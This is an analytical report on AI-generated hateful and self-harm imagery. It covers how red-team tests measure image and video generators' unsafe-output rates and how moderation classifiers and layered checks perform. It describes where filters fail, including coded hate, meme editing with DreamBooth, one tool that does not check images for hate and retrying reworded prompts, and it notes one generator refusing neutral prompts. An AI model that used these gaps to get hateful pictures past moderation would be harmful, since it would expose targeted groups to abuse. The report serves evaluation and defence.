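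Meta's software classified both pictures as acceptable. No human looked at them until the Board took up the case, when Meta's staff also judged them acceptable. The Board disagreed and found that each picture created a risk of "likely and imminent harm". It also thought Meta's guidance for reviewers was too formulaic and ignored how pictures convey a message. In *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), a page that it later updated, Meta said it would remove both pictures and consider adding visual signs to its rules on accusing a whole group of serious crimes. Meta promised the removal at the end of April 2025, more than eight months after the riots.

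The Board assessed a risk and did not establish that either picture led anyone to commit violence. The picture with the meeting place had fewer than 1,000 views, and it advertised a gathering planned for three days after the riots ended. A false post about the killer's identity was shared more than six million times. In this case, the rumour seems to have mattered far more than the generated pictures.

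### How much of this applies to generated pictures

The review's searches ended in December 2021, before image generators reached the public, so it can't show whether generated hate has the same effects. It also averages results across speeches, articles and written comments, so that average may not hold for images.

There are still good reasons to expect similar effects on prejudice. Media Matters points out that American racists long used cartoons to spread contempt for Black people. Like those cartoons, an AI-generated video can make a degrading comparison without convincing viewers that the scene took place. Comments under the TikTok videos show that at least some viewers understood the racist message and agreed with it. But these viewers may have held those views already, so the comments aren't evidence that the videos changed anyone's mind.

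Realism matters more when a picture is used to make a factual claim. After the shooting at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, a Facebook post used a generated picture of one of the injured men smiling while a woman painted blood on his face, as if he had faked his wounds. Viewers might dismiss the accusation if they recognise the picture as fake, but if they take it for a photograph, it looks like proof. The picture could distress the man either way. None of the 55 studies measured how a fabricated picture like this affects its victim.

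Researchers could fill much of the gap by showing volunteers hateful pictures made by people and by generators, with and without an AI label, and then measuring their attitudes towards the targeted group. It would be harder to study members of that group ethically, because the review's results on depression suggest that even brief exposure might hurt them.

### What generators change

Hateful caricatures are much older than AI, and anyone with editing software could already make them. Zenith Khan, a co-author of the Indian report, told the Free Press Journal that AI "is not creating new hate but automating existing hate" (*AI-Generated Images Fuel Surge Of Anti-Muslim Hate In India, Finds Report*). Generators change how much effort it takes to make hateful images and what those images can look like.

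The most visible change is that hateful images now take less skill, time and money to make. The 4chan user who made the Pixar poster didn't need to know how to draw or animate. Khan told Al Jazeera that generators had made it possible to turn sexual fantasies into pictures "at speed and at no cost". People can also use generators to put old material into new formats. An antisemitic joke about Jews claiming other people's property began in written comments, and in July 2025 users turned it into videos with Veo 3. People then posted the videos in comment sections to mock victims of antisemitic attacks.

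The evidence is mixed on whether generated images have increased the amount of hate that people see. The Indian accounts posted few generated images until mid-2024 and then many more. Because the researchers studied a fixed set of accounts, this is better evidence of growing use than CyberWell's count. But the data cover only generated posts. If the accounts had previously posted just as many hateful photographs and hand-made memes, their followers might have seen no more hate than before.

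Personal targeting may be the most important change for individuals. The Bondi picture is one example. Another began with a real photograph of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, eating with Orthodox Jewish men. Someone used Grok, the AI model on X, to turn it into a video in which a crying child serves them blood. Making such a video once required considerable skill, but a user can now do it as a reply to the original photograph while people are still talking about it.

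The main counterargument is that distribution and demand matter more than production, and there is good evidence for it. One Instagram account that made fake news reports produced 5.5% of the posts in CyberWell's dataset but received 18.6% of the views. Instagram as a whole had about a quarter of the posts and 65% of the likes, shares and comments. A hateful video that no platform recommends will reach few people, however cheap it was to make. Beatriz Lopes Buarque, a researcher at the London School of Economics, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that watching a video to the end can be enough for TikTok's algorithm to recommend more of the same. Buarque says platforms allow this because "hate is profitable".

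On this view, governments and campaigners should focus mainly on recommendation systems and payments to creators. That seems right for videos with millions of views, but less convincing for personal attacks, because a fabricated picture can hurt its victim even if only colleagues and neighbours see it.

Easy production and wide distribution also reinforce each other. Suppose each hateful video has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming popular. Someone who makes one video a week has about a 5% chance of making a popular one within a year. Someone who uses a generator to make ten a day has a 97% chance, even if the platform's algorithm and the public's demand for hate stay the same. Real videos aren't independent, since viewers tire of repetition and platforms may close the account. But if recommendation depends even partly on chance, generators give people far more chances to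 make a popular video.

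## How often generators produce such pictures

Testers measure how readily an image generator produces harmful pictures by sending it a set of prompts and checking what it returns. They report an unsafe-output rate, which is either the share of prompts that produce a picture judged harmful or the share of generated pictures judged harmful. Recent tests with hateful prompts have found rates from 0.36% to 100%. Both figures can be accurate because testers choose different prompts, leave different safeguards switched on, use different judges and divide by different totals.

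### What goes into a rate

The choice of prompts can more than double the share of pictures classified as harmful. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran six collections of harmful prompts through the same eight open models and checked the pictures with the same two classifiers. The comparison covered sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content. On average, 32.0% of the pictures were classified as harmful with one collection and 74.1% with another. The second collection was the researchers' own, and they had already tried its prompts on two of the eight models and removed those that didn't produce the intended harm. *InGuard* (2026) describes a similar rule in another benchmark, which keeps a prompt only if at least four of five pictures made from it are unsafe. This filtering makes sense for comparing safeguards, since a prompt that never works can't show whether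 a safeguard helps, but it also raises the measured rate.

The measured rate depends on which safeguards were on during the test. Testing a model without its outer checks shows what someone could generate on a home computer, while testing a hosted generator measures the model and the company's checks together. For example, a model might generate hateful pictures for half of all hateful prompts, while the service built around it shows users almost none of them.

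Either a person or another AI model can judge whether a picture is harmful, and the two may give very different answers. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, people found self-harm in 60% of a sample of pictures that the open-weight model FLUX.1-dev made from self-harm prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 12.7% of the full collection of such pictures. For hate, the figures were 62% from people and 18.7% from Amazon's tool. The researchers use the tools' figures only as a lower bound.

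The measured rate also depends on how the judge's question is worded. *Keep It CALM* (2026), which tests a method for making generators safer, asks an AI model whether each picture shows, suggests or implies self-harm or suicide, including the aftermath. A bleak illustration for a prevention leaflet could count, so the resulting rate isn't a rate of glorification. When the researchers used a second AI judge, the overall pattern held, but their method now did only about as well as one rival. Comparisons within a test therefore tend to be more reliable than the percentages themselves.

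Confusion arises mostly over whether the rate is a share of the pictures returned or of the requests made. *AnimalFarm* (2026), a November audit of hateful pictures that feature animals and other characters with human traits, scheduled 14,250 requests to current generators. The generators returned 13,124 pictures, of which 12,584 contained hateful content, or 95.9% of the pictures but 88.3% of the requests. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 when it worked from text alone. Every picture it returned was hateful, but it returned pictures for only 66.6% of requests, so its rate was 100% per picture and 66.6% when refused requests are also counted.

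Refusals can also distort comparisons between generators. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test for stereotypes, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 44.0% of prompts about race. GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3% of all the test's prompts, so the two generators' average scores cover different sets of prompts. Nano Banana 2 also refused some neutral prompts, such as one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. A generator can therefore have a low unsafe-output rate partly because it over-refuses.

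Some researchers generate several pictures from each prompt and count the prompt as a failure if any picture is harmful. Zhang and colleagues use two pictures per prompt in their main results. If each picture independently had a 35% chance of being harmful, about 58% of prompts would count as failures under this rule. Other researchers judge a series of pictures as a whole. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested five current hosted generators and found that more than 80% of the picture stories each one completed were hateful, though the individual pictures looked harmless.

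### The 2023 baseline

In *Unsafe Diffusion*, an early large test that included hateful pictures, Qu and colleagues made 17,208 pictures with four freely available models and reported that 14.56% were unsafe. Two of the models were open stand-ins for OpenAI's DALL·E and DALL·E 2, so the results don't describe OpenAI's own products.

| Source of the prompts | Pictures | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on 4chan | 6,000 | 15.83% |
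| Lexica, a gallery of generated pictures | 4,848 | 27.72% |
| A template the researchers filled in | 360 | 50.56% |
| Ordinary photo captions | 6,000 | 0.50% |
| All four | 17,208 | 14.56% |

More than a third of the pictures came from ordinary captions, which the researchers included as a harmless baseline. Without them, the rate would have been about 22%. If each of the four sources had counted equally, it would have been about 24%. The rate therefore depends on how the sources are weighted, even when the models and their pictures stay the same.

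The 14.56% also combines sexual, violent, disturbing, political and hateful content. Hateful pictures made up between 0.09% and 2.72% of each model's output, and self-harm had no separate category. The researchers classified the pictures with a classifier they had trained. In their own check, it caught 78% of unsafe pictures, and 87% of those it flagged were unsafe.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether people could use these models to make new versions of hateful memes. They first entered the names of 20 popular memes as prompts. Three of the models couldn't produce any of the memes, and the fourth produced four, one of them hateful. The researchers then used three editing methods to combine two well-known hateful memes with new targets, such as a politician or a country. With the most successful method, DreamBooth, 24% of the results kept the features of the original meme and clearly showed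 the new target. The other two methods succeeded 9% and 10% of the time.

The 24% comes from 100 pictures that two of the researchers checked by hand, so chance alone would allow a true rate of anywhere from about 17% to 33%. It measures how often the method worked for someone who had the meme and the model and intended to combine them, not how often Stable Diffusion's pictures were hateful in general. A failed attempt took almost no time or money, so this success rate was enough for anyone willing to discard three pictures out of four. Current generators follow instructions much better, so the 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest.

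### Open models with the outer filters off

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, from October 2026, tested five open models with their outer filters switched off. The researchers used a language model to turn real news captions into harmful prompts. Eight people then rated a sample of 1,500 pictures, 250 for each of five kinds of harmful prompt and 250 for the original captions. Hate prompts produced hateful pictures in 46.0% of cases, and self-harm prompts produced self-harm pictures in 34.5%.

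The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Hateful pictures from hate prompts | Self-harm pictures from self-harm prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 70% | 58% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62% | 60% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 36% | 28% |
| AbsoluteReality | 32% | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 28% | 22% |

Each percentage is based on about 50 pictures, which is enough to separate the top two models from the rest but not to rank the other three on hate. Juggernaut-XL and AbsoluteReality are versions that hobbyists retrained and advertise as able to make sexual pictures. They were no worse than the standard models on hate or self-harm, and AbsoluteReality produced only about two self-harm pictures. Loosening a model's limits on sexual content evidently doesn't loosen its limits on all other forbidden content.

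The two models that produced the most hateful pictures are among the more capable of the five, which suggests that skill explains part of the difference in rates. A weak model may fail to draw a hateful scene for the same reason it fails to draw a complicated harmless one. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for other harms, with stronger models generally producing more harmful pictures. A low rate for an old model therefore does not necessarily mean that its developers made it safe.

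The rates fall considerably if mild cases don't count.

| Ratings counted as harmful | Hate prompts | Self-harm prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, moderate and extreme | 46.0% | 34.5% |
| Moderate and extreme | 27.6% | 22.9% |
| Extreme only | 20.4% | 15.7% |

Leaving out mild cases removes ambiguous symbols but also some coded hate. The hate figures are less certain than the self-harm figures because annotators agreed less about hate. *InGuard* notes that benchmarks in this field generally record how often a risk appears but not how severe it is, so most published rates can't be broken down by severity.

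The self-harm prompts produced violent pictures in 71.9% of cases and pictures of self-harm in 34.5%, the study's headline rate. In many of the pictures, raters apparently saw an injury but did not see that it was self-inflicted. If the study had counted any harmful result from a self-harm prompt, its headline rate would have been at least 71.9%. Neither figure measures glorification, because raters counted depictions of self-harm as well as promotion of it.

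These results apply to a user who deliberately asks for harm and has removed the filters. The original news captions produced no self-harm pictures, and only 2.0% of the pictures made from them were hateful, nearly all mildly. Many of the harmful pictures looked artificial, which limits their use as fake evidence more than their use as caricatures. Raters considered 30.9% of FLUX.1-dev's harmful pictures clearly realistic, but only 1.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the model that most often produced hateful pictures.

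Li, Shi and colleagues found almost the same rate for hate with their benchmark, *T2ISafety*. They collected about 300 prompts for each harm category and trained an AI model to judge the pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced safe pictures for 54.3% of the hate prompts and unsafe ones for the other 45.7%. The match with 46.0% is a coincidence, since the models, prompts and judges were all different. T2ISafety includes hate among six kinds of toxic content, such as humiliation and violence, but has no category for self-harm, so its overall toxicity score doesn't measure how a generator handles requests about suicide.

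### OpenAI's test of its hosted generator

OpenAI's figures are much lower because it tests its generators with its own checks switched on. For the ChatGPT Images 2.5 system card, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures and ran them through the whole system. An automated evaluation sorted the results into safe pictures, blocked requests and unsafe pictures that would have reached the user. These are the figures for Sunburst, one of the product's two models.

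| Type of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Upper 95% limit (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | About 2.0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | About 3.3% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | About 9% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures and doesn't appear in the card. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but its percentages match one unsafe picture from about 278 hate prompts, three from 265 self-harm prompts and none from 39 extremism prompts. If those prompts were a random sample of similar ones, the results would be consistent with true rates up to the limits in the table. The zero for extremism is weaker evidence of safety than the 0.36% for hate because it comes from so few prompts.

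Small counts also make it hard to compare categories or versions. One failure in 278 and three in 265 are close enough that the system may be equally good at stopping both kinds of picture. The previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, had a rate of 2.56% for extremism, which is one picture from 39 prompts, so the fall to zero in the new version may be due to chance. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant.

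Counting every prompt makes the checks look slightly better than they are, because most of the prompts led to a safe picture. Of the 34 or so hate prompts that ended in either a block or an unsafe picture, one produced an unsafe picture, or roughly 3%. For self-harm, three out of 62 did, or roughly 5%. These percentages roughly show how often the checks fail when they are needed. They may still be too low, since the system could have blocked some requests that would have produced a safe picture.

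A more serious uncertainty is whether the pictures labelled safe were all safe. OpenAI says that its automated labels may contain errors, but it doesn't estimate how many. About 244 of the hate prompts produced a picture that the evaluation labelled safe. If 5% of those pictures (an invented figure) contained coded hate that the evaluation missed, there would be 12 more failures, and the rate would rise from 0.36% to 4.7%. Even a fairly accurate judge can therefore leave a very low rate badly wrong. The same problem could affect the self-harm results, because a peaceful picture that makes death look appealing may contain nothing that software would flag.

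OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the test or see how many used coded language. The card is still more informative than a general promise to block hate, because it separates the harms, defines the outcomes and reports the failures.

### The Anti-Defamation League's video test

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found much less reassuring results for video. Between August and October 2025, its analysts sent 50 prompts to four video generators. Some prompts openly referred to extremist groups or mass shooters, and others used coded language and conspiracy theories. According to ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, the tools produced videos "at least 40% of the time".

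| Generator | Refused | Produced a video | Share of prompts that produced a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sora 2 | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Google's Veo 3 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Hedra's Character-3 | 2 | 48 | 96% |
| OpenAI's Sora 1 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

The headline 40% is the rate for Sora 2, the lowest of the four generators. Across all four, 158 of 200 attempts (79%) produced a video, about twice the headline rate.

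The difference between Sora 1 and Sora 2 is too large to be due to chance. It shows that a company can make a generator refuse many more of these requests, but it may overstate how much Sora 2 improved in general. ADL had shared several of its prompts with OpenAI after an earlier test, and Sora 2 refused them. OpenAI may have fixed the underlying weakness or little more than those examples, and testing new prompts on the same themes would have helped to show which.

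ADL counted refusals but didn't publish a separate count of hateful videos. It says the videos varied in how closely they followed the prompts, so some may have left out the hateful part. Others clearly included it, for example when all four generators showed a visibly Jewish man operating a machine that controls the weather, an allusion to an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The refusal counts also cover more than hateful depiction, because many of the prompts about mass shooters and violent online groups didn't target a protected group.

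### Why 0.36% and 40% can both be right

ADL counts every video as a failure, while OpenAI counts a picture as a success if it is safe. Under ADL's rule, Sunburst would fail about 88% of the prompts in OpenAI's own hate test, because it blocked only 11.9% of them. Sora 2 refused 60% of ADL's prompts, which gave it a failure rate of 40%. Under OpenAI's rule, that rate would be lower if some of its 20 videos were harmless.

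Each rule has merit. Refusals are easy to count because no one has to judge what a picture means. But a generator that turns a hateful request into a harmless picture has also prevented the harm, and counting this as a failure would encourage companies to refuse more than necessary. OpenAI's rule is closer to what matters if the judge can recognise coded hate. ADL's analysts know those codes well, so the most useful test would have people like them examine every result from OpenAI's prompts.

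The tests also covered different kinds of generator. ADL tested video generators in 2025, while OpenAI's figures are for a picture generator released later. ADL chose its prompts partly because extremists use such language to avoid moderation. OpenAI's hate prompts were also meant to be difficult, but nobody outside the company knows how closely they resemble ADL's.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Divided by | Rate |
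|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | A picture with any of five harms | All pictures, including those from ordinary captions | 14.56% |
| *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* | A picture at least mildly hateful | Pictures from hate prompts | 46.0% |
| *AnimalFarm*, GPT Image 2 | A hateful picture | Text requests | 66.6% |
| OpenAI, Sunburst | An unsafe picture that passes every check | Hate prompts | 0.36% |
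| ADL, Sora 2 | Any video | All prompts | 40% |

The result for GPT Image 2 in *AnimalFarm* is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. This appears to be the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, for which OpenAI also reports a hate rate of 0.36%. *AnimalFarm* counted only hateful pictures, so the treatment of safe results can't explain the gap. ChatGPT may apply checks that researchers don't encounter when they use the model through a different service. The prompts are more likely to explain most of the gap, because *AnimalFarm* concentrates on hate expressed through characters that aren't realistic people.

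GPT Image 2's refusal rate varies widely with the prompts. It returned no picture for 0.3% of the requests in the stereotype test and for 33.4% of the text requests in *AnimalFarm*, while *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that it refused 5.38%. *FVH-Bench* tested 11 hosted generators with 669 requests for pictures that could help someone cause harm, such as fake records, dangerous diagrams and persuasive posters. The average refusal rate was only 2.45%. The requests covered hate and self-harm, but the paper grouped hate with extremism and harassment, and self-harm with drug misuse. It reported refusals only for all topics together, so the 2.45% isn't a rate for either hate or self-harm.

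OpenAI's 0.36% is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT stops most of the hateful pictures that OpenAI's testers thought to request and its judge could recognise, but not that it stops unfamiliar or coded hate. The results from *AnimalFarm* and ADL suggest that generators are weakest against such hate, although they can't show how often real users exploit this.

### From test prompts to ordinary use

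No published test gives the rate of hateful or self-harm pictures in ordinary use. OpenAI says that its figures do not represent how often such prompts arise in real traffic, and Zhu and colleagues say the same about theirs. To calculate the number of harmful pictures that a service shows, we would need two more figures:

harmful pictures shown = (harmful requests × failure rate) + (ordinary requests × accident rate)

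Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them seek a hateful picture. At OpenAI's failure rate of 0.36%, it would show about four hateful pictures a day in response to those 1,000 requests. At 2.0%, the upper limit for OpenAI's result, it would show 20, and at *AnimalFarm*'s 66.6% it would show 666. If one in a million ordinary requests also produced a hateful picture by accident, that would add about ten a day. At the 0.36% rate, most of the hateful pictures would go to people who had not asked for them.

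Tests with ordinary prompts are far too small to measure such rare accidents. Qu and colleagues' classifier flagged about 30 of the 6,000 pictures made from harmless captions, but the flagged pictures covered all five kinds of harm, and the researchers found only some of them unsafe on inspection. In the October 2026 study, none of the 250 pictures made from news captions showed self-harm, which is still consistent with a true rate of about 1.5%. To show with reasonable confidence that accidents happen less than once in a million requests, testers would need about 3 million pictures in a row without one.

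The failure rate for harmful requests may also change when real people make them. Many would give up after a refusal, but a determined user could try again with different wording. If each attempt had an independent 0.36% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 30% chance of at least one unsafe picture. Real attempts aren't independent. Users learn from refusals, which raises their chance of success, but the company may close their accounts, which lowers it. A test that sends a fixed list of prompts doesn't measure either effect.

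A reliable count of the pictures shown to users would not measure how many people see them or how much harm they cause. One user may delete a hateful picture, while another posts it and reaches a million people. A picture that glorifies self-harm may be seen only by the person who requested it, who may also be the person it is most likely to hurt. A generator with a lower unsafe-output rate could therefore cause more harm than another if more of its users are vulnerable or if its pictures spread further.

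Companies that run hosted generators are best placed to fill the first gap. They could draw a random sample of real requests, remove personal details and have trained people judge the pictures. OpenAI says it has examined how harms appear in actual use and changed its evaluations as a result, but the Images 2.5 card gives no rate from that work. No company has records to sample for open-weight models run on private computers.

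## Classifiers that screen prompts and pictures

OpenAI's low failure rates come from tests of its whole service, and much of that service's protection comes from classifiers that screen requests and finished pictures. Tests published in 2026 suggest that classifiers can be good at recognising self-harm in pictures. Classifiers are much weaker on hate, partly because some widely used tools don't check pictures for it at all.

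### How filters reach a decision

A blocklist rejects any prompt that contains a listed word, so a list that included "suicide" would block a request for a suicide helpline poster. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company still used blocklists alongside more flexible filters and based the lists partly on early users' prompts.

A prompt classifier scores the whole text. Developers train it on labelled examples, so it can learn that "suicide" next to "helpline" is usually harmless. But a prompt doesn't reliably predict the picture it will produce, so hosted generators also check the picture.

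The simplest picture filters work rather like blocklists. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an external filter added to Stable Diffusion 3.5 for testing. The filter compares a picture's CLIP embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, with the embeddings of a fixed set of forbidden concepts, and blocks the picture if it closely matches one. Most of these concepts are sexual, so the filter misses most other harmful pictures.

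For DALL·E 3, OpenAI trained a classifier to detect sexual pictures. The classifier used CLIP to turn each picture into numbers and a small additional model to turn those numbers into a score. The developers first labelled a training picture as unsafe if a text filter had flagged its prompt, but many of these labels were wrong because flagged prompts could still produce safe pictures. They then rated the pictures with a Microsoft tool and checked 1,024 of them by hand to decide which rating should count as unsafe.

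The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To fix this, the developers pasted sexual pictures into harmless ones, covering a fifth of the area. They pasted harmless pictures into others so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting that something had been pasted. After all the improvements, which included checking three sections of each picture separately, the classifier caught 50 of 64 difficult pictures, up from one. A filter for hate has the same problem when the only hateful detail is a badge on one person in a crowd.

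Newer classifiers are language models that also accept pictures. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, describes a model that receives a picture, a written policy and the question of whether the picture breaks the policy. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No". If Y and N are the probabilities that the model gives to those two words, the score at the standard temperature setting is:

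score = (Y + α) / (Y + N + 2α)

Suppose Y has a probability of 0.6 and N has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words. With α set to zero, the score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Raising α to 0.1 lowers it to 0.70. A larger α pulls every score towards 0.5, which makes the model less confident.

A company can change what such a model blocks by rewriting the policy, without collecting thousands of new labelled pictures. It is less certain how well this works for policies the model wasn't trained on. Google trained ShieldGemma 2 for only three policies, which cover sexual, violent and dangerous content. Google also instructed the model to follow a policy's exact wording without adding interpretation. This makes its decisions more predictable, but it could make coded hate harder to detect, because policies rarely spell out what coded hate means.

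ChatGPT Images 2.0 combines both approaches. Text classifiers refuse some requests before they reach the generator. A "safety reasoning model", trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then checks the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished picture. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes software that scanned individual frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts.

### How a threshold turns a score into a block

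Someone must choose a threshold before a classifier's score can be used to block a prompt or picture. Rekognition, a picture-analysis service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers set a minimum confidence and drops every label that scores below it. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation tool that returns a score from 0 to 1 for each kind of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the results as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocks. For example, a developer could block pictures that score above 0.8 and send those between 0.3 and 0.8 to a human reviewer.

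The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a company considers showing a harmful picture nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If 10% of the pictures with a given score are harmful, showing them is as bad on average as blocking them (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1), so the company should block any picture with a risk above 10%. If it considered the two mistakes equally bad, it should block only pictures with a risk above 50%.

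This calculation works only if a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance of harm. Even if it does today, an update to the classifier can change what the scores mean. OpenAI warns that developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate their thresholds when it upgrades the tool.

### Two layers of checks in ChatGPT Images 2.0

The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April 2026, shows how much each layer contributes. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and let the generator draw them. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine which pictures broke the rules. It then measured which of those pictures each layer would have caught.

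| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| All pictures either harmless or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

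In standard mode, the image layer caught more violating pictures than the prompt layer, but the prompt layer caught 60 that the image layer missed. Without the prompt layer, 87 violating pictures would have got through instead of 27. OpenAI blocks a picture if either layer flags it. Requiring both to flag it would have caught only 469 of the 685 violating pictures, or 68%, though it would presumably have blocked fewer harmless ones.

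The image layer missed 12.7% of the violating pictures and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If these misses had been unrelated, both layers would have missed about 2.9%, or 20 pictures. Both missed 27, so some pictures may be difficult for both layers, although a gap of seven is close to what chance could produce. In thinking mode, both missed 58 pictures, almost the same as the 56 or so expected if the misses were unrelated.

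This is encouraging, but the test can't reveal every shared weakness. If the grader also missed the coded hate in a picture, that picture would count as safe and would not be among the 685.

Thinking mode looks worse if we consider only the share of violating pictures caught, which fell from 96.1% to 87.5%. But this mode turns many harmful requests into safe pictures, so there was less to catch. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all pictures that were harmful and got through:

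- Standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% = 0.87%
- Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% = 0.84%

This is probably because thinking mode fixes the most obvious requests, which the filters would have caught anyway, and leaves a higher proportion of difficult ones. The main benefit in this test was fewer blocks rather than fewer harmful pictures. Violating pictures that the layers caught made up 21% of the pictures in standard mode and 6% in thinking mode. OpenAI ran the same prompts several times in thinking mode to collect enough violating pictures, so one difficult prompt may account for several of the 58 misses.

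The card doesn't report hate or self-harm separately from other violations, so the figure for either could be much lower than the overall 96.1%. It also doesn't report how many harmless pictures the layers would have blocked in this test, and a filter that blocked everything would score 100% on every safety measure in the table. OpenAI has since published cards for Images 2.5 and 2.6. All such figures come from fixed sets of prompts, and in practice determined users sometimes get past filters.

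### Three moderation tools compared

Many smaller companies use moderation tools from a large supplier instead of building their own. The October 2026 study *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* tested three such tools on its 1,500 generated pictures: OpenAI's moderation tool, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma 2, which anyone can download. The results for OpenAI's tool don't apply to ChatGPT Images, which uses the safety reasoning model.

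The self-harm category in OpenAI's moderation tool covers pictures that promote, encourage or depict self-harm, so the tool isn't meant to separate glorification from depiction. Its hate category covers only text, and the tool gives any picture submitted without text a hate score of zero. In its launch announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI said it was working to extend more categories to pictures. Hate was still text-only in OpenAI's guide in late 2026, more than two years after the date in the model's name.

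Amazon offers hate detection for pictures, but only for symbols. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* lists Nazi, white supremacist and extremist symbols, and puts self-harm under graphic violence. Google's policy on dangerous content mentions instructions for suicide, but none of Google's three standard policies covers hate.

The researchers counted a picture as flagged if its score was above 0.5. They used human ratings as the correct answers and treated even mild cases as harmful.

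| Tool and harm | Does the tool check pictures for it? | Precision | Recall | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-harm | Yes | 93.3% | 14.9% | 0.95 |
| Rekognition, self-harm | Yes | 17.5% | 64.9% | 0.71 |
| ShieldGemma 2, self-harm | Suicide instructions only | 9.4% | 58.5% | 0.68 |
| OpenAI, hate | No | 3.5% | 4.3% | 0.49 |
| Rekognition, hate | Symbols only | 100% | 6.8% | 0.53 |
| ShieldGemma 2, hate | Not by default | 22.4% | 56.0% | 0.64 |

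**Self-harm.** OpenAI's tool caught only about 14 of the 94 pictures that showed self-harm, because the threshold of 0.5 was too high for this category. Its AUC-ROC of 0.95 means that it nearly always scored a picture of self-harm above one without it.

An AUC-ROC of 0.95 lets us calculate the least that a lower threshold would help. It leaves an area of 0.05 above the curve of recall against false alarms. Suppose a developer accepted false alarms on 20% of the other pictures, roughly Rekognition's rate. If recall were below 75% there, it would also be below 75% at every lower false-alarm rate, and the area above that part of the curve would exceed 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.05. Recall must therefore be at least about 75%, compared with Rekognition's 64.9%. The study doesn't report which threshold would achieve this, so a developer would have to find it with labelled pictures.

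Rekognition might also improve with a lower threshold, but these results can't show whether it would. If a tool outputs only yes or no, its AUC-ROC is (1 + recall − false-alarm rate) / 2. For hate, that is (1 + 0.068 − 0) / 2, or 0.53, which matches the published figure. For self-harm, the formula gives 0.72, very close to the published 0.71. The researchers therefore probably had no scores below the cut-off, which would fit with Rekognition dropping low-confidence labels.

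OpenAI's tool had an AUC-ROC of 0.49 for hateful pictures, which is no better than guessing. No threshold can fix this, because lowering it would add harmful and harmless pictures at about the same rate. Only 3.5% of the pictures the tool flagged were hateful, compared with about 16% expected from flagging at random.

The tool has no hate score for pictures, so the researchers used its highest score for any other harm. The 0.49 therefore shows that scores for violence, sex and self-harm don't reveal hate, which is unsurprising in a collection full of gory and sexual pictures. It doesn't show that OpenAI tried to detect hateful pictures and failed, but the result is just as bad for a developer who assumes that the tool covers them.

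The researchers made the same substitution for ShieldGemma 2. Based on the reported percentages, it flagged about 585 pictures in both the hate test and the self-harm test, so the researchers may have used one general score for both. They could have given it a written policy against hate, although Google hadn't trained it for one. The setup may also have put the model at a disadvantage. On sexual pictures, it did no better than guessing in this study, while Google's own test found precision of 87.6% and recall of 89.7%. Neither paper explains the difference.

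Rekognition flagged about 16 pictures as hateful and was right every time, as one might expect from a detector of well-known symbols, but it missed the other 93% of hateful pictures. Counting mild cases as harmless raises its recall only to 13.2%, so ambiguous pictures explain only a small part of what it missed. A company that relied on it would catch some Nazi flags but miss most degrading caricatures.

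### Why rare harms produce so many false alarms

Rekognition's 17.5% precision on self-harm would be much worse in ordinary use, where self-harm is far rarer than in the study. The published percentages imply that it correctly flagged 61 of the 94 self-harm pictures and wrongly flagged about 287 of the other 1,406, or 20%. The expected precision for any level of rarity is:

precision = (recall × share harmful) / (recall × share harmful + false-alarm rate × share harmless)

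Suppose that one picture in 1,000 shows self-harm. Among a million pictures, Rekognition would flag 649 of the 1,000 that show self-harm and about 204,000 that don't, so only about 0.3% of the pictures it flagged would show self-harm.

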